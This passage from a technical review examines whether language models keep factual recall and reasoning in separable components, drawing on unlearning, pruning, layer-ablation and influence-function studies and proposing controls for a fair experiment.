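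This suggests that losing what a model learned from one document would usually hurt its recall of a fact more than its use of a method. But in the larger model, the top documents held a slightly greater share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning drew more broadly on many documents. Ruis and colleagues say this could be noise, or could arise because a model may have to see a fact many times to memorize it. They also examined only a sample of the training text, so they may have missed rare documents that mattered more.

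Later work supports the general picture but weakens some details. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the text containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions identified that text. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern, so a document can rank highly for other reasons.

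In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the training data and retrained a model with 152 million parameters. The model learned from web text and arithmetic that included multiplication followed by addition. The test reversed the order, for example by adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3. The model solved 17 of 200 problems before the further training and 148 after it when a random part of the data was removed. It solved none when trained without the worked examples, and 126 without isolated sums. Removing the same kind of calculation written in ordinary sentences made almost no difference (about 144).

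The worked examples were in the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them as much to learn the format as to learn the method. Lee and colleagues also found that rankings of individual passages in one training run were almost unrelated to those in another, while the importance of each type of text was stable. This makes Ruis and colleagues' conclusions about kinds of document more credible than their conclusions about particular documents, although the two teams estimated influence differently.

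Support from many training documents does not by itself explain the results of the curvature edit. The reasoning questions in the Cohere study were all mathematical, yet arithmetic in OLMo-2 was at least as fragile as recall. These results are compatible because thousands of documents may teach addition and still make up only a tiny share of the training text. Average curvature reflects that share, not the number of documents. Nobody has traced logic puzzles to training documents as the Cohere study did for mathematics.

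### Frequent facts and connected facts

Frequency and connectedness are hard to separate because a famous person appears in many texts and has many links to other people and places. Krishnan and colleagues came closest to isolating frequency by using invented biographies, and found that frequent facts were harder to unlearn. Shah and colleagues measured connections in their Harry Potter experiments but did not hold frequency constant.

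Some evidence suggests that connections between facts help at least with learning. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Christoph and colleagues (2025), whose models recalled some facts even though the two names involved were not found together in the training text. Christoph and colleagues attribute this partly to related facts and partly to a tendency to favor certain answers. Frequency is also hard to measure for anything more complex than a pair of names. *Rewriting History* (2025) points out that exam questions may mention several names or none, so there may be no pair to count.

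A cleaner experiment would train a model on facts about four groups of invented people. Facts about two of the groups would appear ten times as often as facts about the other two. Within each pair, people in one group would share employers, towns and relatives with many others, while people in the other would have no such links. The wording would be equally varied across all four groups. Researchers could then make the model unlearn the same number of facts from each group.

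Tests of whether connections to other facts protect a fact would need at least two unlearning methods, because connections may protect it when a model learns substitute answers but make it more vulnerable to gradient ascent. Learning substitute answers leaves the routes to the original fact in place, and a well-connected fact has more of them. Such routes can greatly help recall. Gekhman and colleagues found that, on one set of simple questions, an intact model did as well with only the related facts from its own reasoning as with the full reasoning.

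Under gradient ascent, the same links can spread the damage. If 20 facts in the forget set use the same weight direction, training pushes on that direction for all 20, but it pushes on an isolated fact's direction for that fact only. This would explain the reversal that Shah and colleagues saw, but their models may simply have learned to respond poorly to certain names.

### Why narrow training is easy to reverse

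Unlearning usually takes the form of a short period of further training on a narrow set of texts, and such changes often don't last. In 2026, *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* offered an explanation based on Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters. The researchers varied how much of the data was new material and how much came from pre-training. They then trained the model on pre-training text alone and tracked the loss on the new material. For a small change Δ in the weights, that loss changes by roughly

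ΔL ≈ g · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

where g is the gradient of the loss on the new material and H is its curvature. The first term is positive when the later training pushes directly against what the model has just learned. The second can be large even when there is no such conflict. Suppose g · Δ is zero and the weights move by 0.1. With a curvature of 4 in that direction, the loss rises by 0.02, but with a curvature of 400, it rises by 2.

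The second term mattered more when the new material was more concentrated, because curvature rose in the direction that later training took. A model can therefore lose a new behavior even if nothing in the later text contradicts it.

The researchers measured curvature on different text in the two cases, which explains why sharp curvature makes behavior fragile here even though the curvature edit spared the sharp directions and deleted the flat ones. Like a memorized passage, narrowly trained behavior can be sharp on its own training material and flat on ordinary text. Further training on ordinary text then moves the weights with little resistance, and even a small movement spoils the behavior.

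*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) estimates how much of its pre-training a model forgets during fine-tuning by multiplying the square of the distance the weights move by the curvature in that direction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that fine-tuning can drift into directions an earlier skill depends on even if it starts almost at right angles to them. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained to refuse harmful requests scored lower on safety when the training examples were less varied, which the researchers link to a stronger pull back to earlier behavior.

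This account fits the models that could still complete the biographies after learning to say "I don't know", the edited models that returned to the old fact partway through their reasoning, and the finding that the layers critical for mathematics stayed the same through later training. But narrow training also tends to be late and brief, and the Pythia experiment varied only how concentrated the material was. Timing may matter less than narrowness. Late training can also leave lasting traces. Nguyen, Le and Tran conclude that further fine-tuning shifts a model's safety training to less influential weights rather than erasing it.

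### When removing weights improves recall

Removing part of a model's weights sometimes improves factual recall, so recall does not depend only on how many weights hold a fact. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found this in *The Truth is in There* using LASER, a method that splits one weight matrix into components by singular value decomposition, keeps the largest and deletes the rest. They tested GPT-J on questions such as what Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was (French). Reducing a single late feed-forward matrix raised accuracy from 13.3 to 24.1 percent without retraining, while perplexity on ordinary text rose from 4.8 to at most 5.0.

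The gains were largest for rare facts, which Sharma and colleagues identified by counting training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. When the intact model got these questions wrong, it often answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". When the researchers deleted the large components and kept only the small ones, the model also produced common words, or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the name of the wrong language.

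*The Truth Is in There* (2023), which introduced LASER, suggests that the large and small components of a weight matrix favor different answers, and that combining them produces a generic compromise. For example, the large components might give "French" a score of 2.0 and "the" 1.5, while the small ones add 0.2 to "French" and 1.0 to "the". The intact model then answers "the", by 2.5 to 2.2, and deleting the small components changes the answer to "French". *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) gives a similar explanation, in which feed-forward layers store associations such as following "in" with a common word, and LASER removes some of them.

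How much LASER improves recall depends on the layer reduced, the model and the task. Sharma and colleagues searched for the best layer and amount to remove, though they tested the chosen setting on separate questions. Reducing early layers harmed performance. Accuracy on the same factual questions rose only 2 points in Llama-2-7B, and accuracy on the multi-hop questions in HotPotQA hardly changed in either model. The benefit isn't specific to facts, since Llama-2 rose from 44.8 to 63.4 percent on one logic test, though GPT-J rose only from 37.1 to 38.3 percent.

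The curvature edit also removed components from late feed-forward matrices, yet it seemed to damage rare facts most. The two teams chose their settings for opposite purposes, one to raise accuracy and the other to stop recitation, and GPT-J stored many facts that it could not express before the edit. Rare facts may be both weakly stored and easily overridden by competing answers. If so, removing components helps when it removes only the competing answers and harms when it also removes the fact. Researchers could distinguish these effects by recording the scores of the correct answer and its main rivals before and after an edit, instead of only whether the model answered correctly.

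## What a fair comparison between the two tasks requires

The way researchers score answers can change which layers of a model seem to matter, even when the questions stay the same. Song, Wang and colleagues show this in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* by removing one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scoring the same MMLU exam questions in different ways. In likelihood scoring, the option to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer, while in generation the model has to write an answer.

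With likelihood scoring, removing a layer sharply reduced accuracy only if it was one of the earliest. With generated answers, removing middle or deep layers also did substantial harm. Song and colleagues conclude that likelihood scoring underestimates damage. But scoring generated answers can exaggerate it, because a damaged model may give the right answer in a form that is marked wrong.

This complicates their broader conclusion that knowledge relies on early layers and reasoning on deeper ones. They tested common sense with likelihood scoring and GSM8K arithmetic with written solutions, so both the task and the scoring method changed. On HellaSwag, removing an early layer of Llama cost up to 30 points by the standard measure, while removing a later one cost almost nothing. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B depended heavily on layers 6, 23 and 35, and the worst losses exceeded 50 points. The pattern was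 similar whether the prompt contained one solved example or four. Llama lost 60 points or more on GSM8K without certain early or middle layers, so even with written solutions, arithmetic doesn't always depend most on the deepest layers.

Song and colleagues disabled single attention heads in Qwen's layer 35, its last. A few of these removals lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points each, while most had little or no effect. In a distilled version of Llama, the largest drops from disabling one head in layers 12, 18 and 30 were only about 3, 1.5 and 0.8 points. Song and colleagues interpret the few influential Qwen heads as reasoning heads, but a head in the last layer acts just before the model chooses a token, so disabling it might spoil any written answer. Asking trivia questions with the same heads disabled would test this.

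Pruning can produce a similar gap between formats. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tests compressed models on the same questions with and without answer options. After heavy pruning, models often could not produce an answer that they could still pick from a list. In one Qwen model, performance on open questions fell slightly in English but severely in languages such as Swahili.

### Guessing and length

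Multiple-choice scores also need a correction for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Its score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. If damage lowers the score from 65 to 45 percent, raw retention is 69 percent (45/65), but k falls from 53 to 27 percent. The model has kept only half of what it knew:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 50%

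A closed-book score that fell from 65 to 45 percent would need almost no correction for guessing, because a blind guess rarely produces the right name. Identical raw scores on two tests can therefore reflect quite different losses if guessing succeeds more often on one of them.

The correction is only approximate. If the model can always rule out one wrong option, it guesses correctly a third of the time, and the corrected retention is 37 percent. Subtracting the guessing score also magnifies errors. A 2-point error in the damaged model's score changes raw retention by 3 points and corrected retention by 5.

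A fair comparison must account for the number of steps in each task, as well as for guessing, which makes knowledge look more robust than it is. The same damage to each step lowers accuracy more on a longer task, which makes reasoning look more fragile than it is. Suppose damage lowers the accuracy of each step from 0.98 to 0.95. A one-step task retains 97 percent of its original accuracy (0.95/0.98). Accuracy on a twenty-step task falls from 67 percent (0.98²⁰) to 36 percent (0.95²⁰), which is 54 percent of its original value.

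The calculation also works in reverse. If a task with n steps has retention R, each step has retention R^(1/n), assuming that steps fail independently and the model never corrects itself. When Nepal and colleagues removed the most critical layers, the models kept 20 to 40 percent of their mathematics scores. On TriviaQA, the models kept 70 to 90 percent of their scores after the largest drops.

| Steps in each problem | Retention per step |
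|---|---|
| 2 | 45–63% |
| 4 | 67–80% |
| 8 | 82–89% |

If a problem takes eight steps, each step would be about as robust as a trivia answer, but if it takes two, each would be clearly more fragile. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, so length could explain anything from a small part of the gap to all of it. However, removing layers also hurt accuracy on the sums that Shrestha and colleagues scored on the next token alone, which involve no written steps.

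### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

A model can fail to state a fact that it still recognizes. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on multiple-choice medical questions and then tested their general knowledge. The table shows results for two of the models. Exact match requires an accepted answer and nothing else, while the F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words.

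| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-3B, before | Qwen2.5-3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, exact match | 65.03 | 43.95 | 30.57 | 1.04 |
| TriviaQA, F1 | 71.04 | 56.59 | 39.10 | 13.58 |
| MMLU, non-medical subjects | 64.82 | 65.51 | 66.74 | 67.45 |

Judged by exact match on TriviaQA, Qwen seems to have lost nearly all its trivia, yet its multiple-choice score on MMLU rose slightly. The two benchmarks cover different facts, so the researchers also tested a set of TriviaQA facts in both formats. Exact match on that set fell from 63.1 to 43.8 percent, but multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The first token of the right answer also stayed near the top of the model's ranking.

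They then examined 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the trained one had not. In 77.3 percent of cases, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format. The medical examples had paired each answer with an explanation, so the model had probably learned to add explanations. Adding four solved examples to the prompt recovered 90.0 percent of the 300 answers. At least 38 of the recovered answers had not had length or format problems, so some apparently genuine errors were recoverable too.

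For most of these questions, then, the model still had the fact but had lost either access to it or the tendency to state it briefly. But choosing the right option doesn't prove that a fact is intact. A model that retains only the information that a film's director was American might pick Steven Spielberg from a list of otherwise European directors, even if it couldn't produce his name without the list.

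The damage here came from fine-tuning, and pruning or ablation may destroy more. Researchers can still run the same checks after either one, by asking for the fact in an open question, in a multiple-choice question, and with solved examples in the prompt. If only the open question fails, it would be wrong to report the fact as lost.

### The limits of double dissociation

Even with perfect marking, a double dissociation is weaker evidence than it may seem. Shallice (1991) warns in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* that a dissociation can be misleading because tasks differ in how heavily they draw on mental resources. In an example from Shallice's earlier book, a patient can read common words but not rare ones, which may only mean that rare words are harder for the same damaged system.

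Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, explains how this problem can survive even when two patients show opposite patterns. Suppose trivia and sums depend on the same part of a model. Trivia withstands light damage but collapses under heavy damage, while sums decline steadily. The scores might look like this:

| Damage | Trivia | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 95% | 75% |
| Heavy | 10% | 35% |

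The lightly damaged model scores higher on trivia than on sums, and the heavily damaged one scores higher on sums than on trivia. A single shared resource could still explain this pattern, because the heavily damaged model scores lower on both tasks. Ruling that out requires a double dissociation, in which one damaged model does better than the other on trivia and worse on sums.

Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues pruned the 70-billion-parameter Llama to 40 percent sparsity, it lost a larger share of its score on multi-hop questions than on competition mathematics, but at 50 percent it lost a larger share on the mathematics. The small study by Fartale and colleagues does show the right pattern, because disabling the parts of the model used for recall harmed recall more and reasoning less than disabling the parts used for reasoning did.

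That pattern can still occur without a separate module for each task. Davies describes a system with two parts that both contribute to both tasks. If one task relies more on the first part and the other more on the second, partial damage to either part mainly impairs the task that relies on it more. A language model could work this way if trivia and sums used the same two layers in different proportions.

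Plaut (1995) found a double dissociation in a simulated reading network that had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains why. Concrete words had more features of meaning and relied more on "clean-up" units, which corrected errors in those features. Removing connections to these units mainly hurt concrete words, while removing connections from the letters mainly hurt abstract ones. Bullinaria argues that the two locations do contribute differently, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a module.

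Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tried a simpler design with no hidden or clean-up units. They made ten copies of each of ten trained networks and randomly removed 10 to 80 percent of the connections from letters to meanings. Most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. They count this as a double dissociation, although they classed a copy as worse on one type of word even if its error on that type was only slightly larger.

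Chance can easily produce apparent double dissociations. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that those in their single-mechanism network are just the two tails of a bell curve. For example, suppose the difference between the losses on recall and reasoning varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. Among 20 random ablations, there will typically be one that hurts recall about 9 points more than reasoning and another that hurts reasoning about 9 points more than recall. A researcher who reported only those two would seem to have found separate parts for recall and reasoning.

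Bullinaria found that false dissociations disappear as networks grow, because each unit then contributes only a little to the output. Large language models should therefore be less prone to them, except when an ablation targets the few heads or neurons that contribute most.

### Designing the questions

A sound experiment would test the same facts singly and in chains. The model would answer the *Jaws* question both from memory and with its two facts supplied in the prompt, and would also answer a separate question about each fact from memory. If a damaged model fails only when it must answer the *Jaws* question from memory, it can recall the facts and link them, but not do both at once. If it also fails when the prompt supplies the facts, the damage has impaired either its ability to link facts or its ability to read them from the prompt.

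The curvature edit harmed arithmetic but spared logic, so the two need separate scores. Their answers should also resemble the answers to the factual questions. For example, researchers could compare a question about Spielberg's birth year with the sum 1,900 + 46, both of which have the answer 1946. They could also compare questions about a film's director with logic puzzles whose answer is a person's name. Each question should appear both with four answer options and with none, under the same marking rules.

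Before any damage, the model should be about equally accurate on recall and reasoning questions. Selecting only questions it answers correctly would give both tasks a starting score of 100 percent, but some of those answers would be lucky guesses, and the score would fall on a second attempt even without damage. Researchers can avoid this inflated starting score by selecting questions with one wording and measuring the score with another. The model should also be about equally confident in its correct answers on both tasks, since damage will change answers it narrowly prefers before those it strongly prefers.

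A fair comparison should also account for how often each item appears in the training text. In Bullinaria's networks, items that follow a rule survived damage better than exceptions, and frequent items survived better than rare ones. When exceptions appeared 20 times as often as rule-following items, the exceptions survived better. Comparing famous facts with rare sums could therefore give the opposite result from comparing obscure facts with common sums. Researchers could count how often the facts and sums appear in OLMo-2's training text.

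The number of questions limits how small a difference the experiment can detect. Suppose damage turns 20 percent of answers on each task from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right, a net loss of 15 points. The difference between the two tasks' losses then has a standard error of about 2 points with 1,000 questions per task, and about 12 points with 30.

### Damage and recovery

The researchers would then apply each intervention at several strengths, from barely noticeable to severe, and plot accuracy on facts against accuracy on sums. A single shared resource could explain the effects of two interventions if they produce the same curve, but not if their curves clearly differ.

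Researchers should compare each targeted ablation with many random ablations of equal size in the same layers and component types, because one layer may be far more fragile than another. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) handles this by spreading its main lesion proportionally across layers and components, and it also uses a random control.

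Ablations that remove the same number of weights can still do different amounts of damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), disabling one type of attention weight in layers 0 to 12 of a small Gemma model shortened its answers by about 90 percent. Disabling three random sets of the same size barely changed the average length. The chosen weights may have a special role in language, but removing every weight of one type may also be more disruptive than removing the same number of weights scattered across the network.

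*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) reports an extreme case in small transformers that have a separate memory and were trained on invented facts. A matrix about 0.15 percent of the memory's size selects which parts of the memory to read. Zeroing this matrix cut recall of single facts from 99.8 to 1.3 percent, about as large a drop as zeroing the memory's contents caused.

The experiment therefore also needs a control with random deletions that raise perplexity as much as the targeted ablation does. The curvature edit lacked this control. If accuracy on sums fell further after the targeted ablation than after the random deletions, general damage would be a poor explanation for the difference.

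Finally, researchers would retrain the damaged model on half of the facts it had lost and test it on the other half. If untrained facts returned that were unrelated to the trained ones, they must still have been stored. Practice on some sums helps with others, so relearning speed is a better test for addition. If the model relearned addition much faster than it learned an invented operation of similar difficulty, some of the old skill had probably survived. Bullinaria notes that damaged networks often relearn quickly from what remains.

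### What published studies have controlled for

Researchers have used most of these controls, but not together.

| Requirement | Published examples |
|---|---|
| Same facts asked singly and in chains | Niu; Zhong and colleagues, after editing |
| Matched accuracy before damage | None; Fartale and colleagues balanced difficulty but give no starting scores |
| Matched answer format | Gema and colleagues, for single and linked facts |
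| Several strengths of damage | Niu; Zhang and colleagues |
| Random controls of equal size | Fartale and colleagues; Gema and colleagues; Christ and colleagues |
| Matched general damage | Merullo and colleagues, approximately |
| Arithmetic apart from logic | Merullo and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Retraining to test recovery | Shrestha and colleagues; Sreenivas and colleagues |

Niu's experiment comes closest to a direct comparison of recalling facts and linking them. Niu deleted random portions of the memory's contents in five trained models, with three random draws for each portion size. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

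| Memory deleted | Single facts | Two-fact chains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 80.7 |
| 25% | 99.7 | 52.4 |
| 50% | 79.1 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 11.6 | 0.1 |

Lost facts alone can't explain the failures on chains. If facts failed independently, both facts in a chain would survive about 63 percent of the time (0.791²) with half the memory gone. About 51 percent of chains would then be correct, but only 2 percent were.

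Linking is only one possible cause, though. The single facts had all appeared word for word in training, while the chains were new combinations, so the test also compares familiar questions with unfamiliar ones. The near-perfect score on single facts could also hide damage, since a correct answer can lose most of its lead over the alternatives and still rank first. A weakened fact might be precise enough to produce the right word but not to look up the next fact. Testing chains that had also appeared in training, and recording the probability of each answer, would help separate these explanations.
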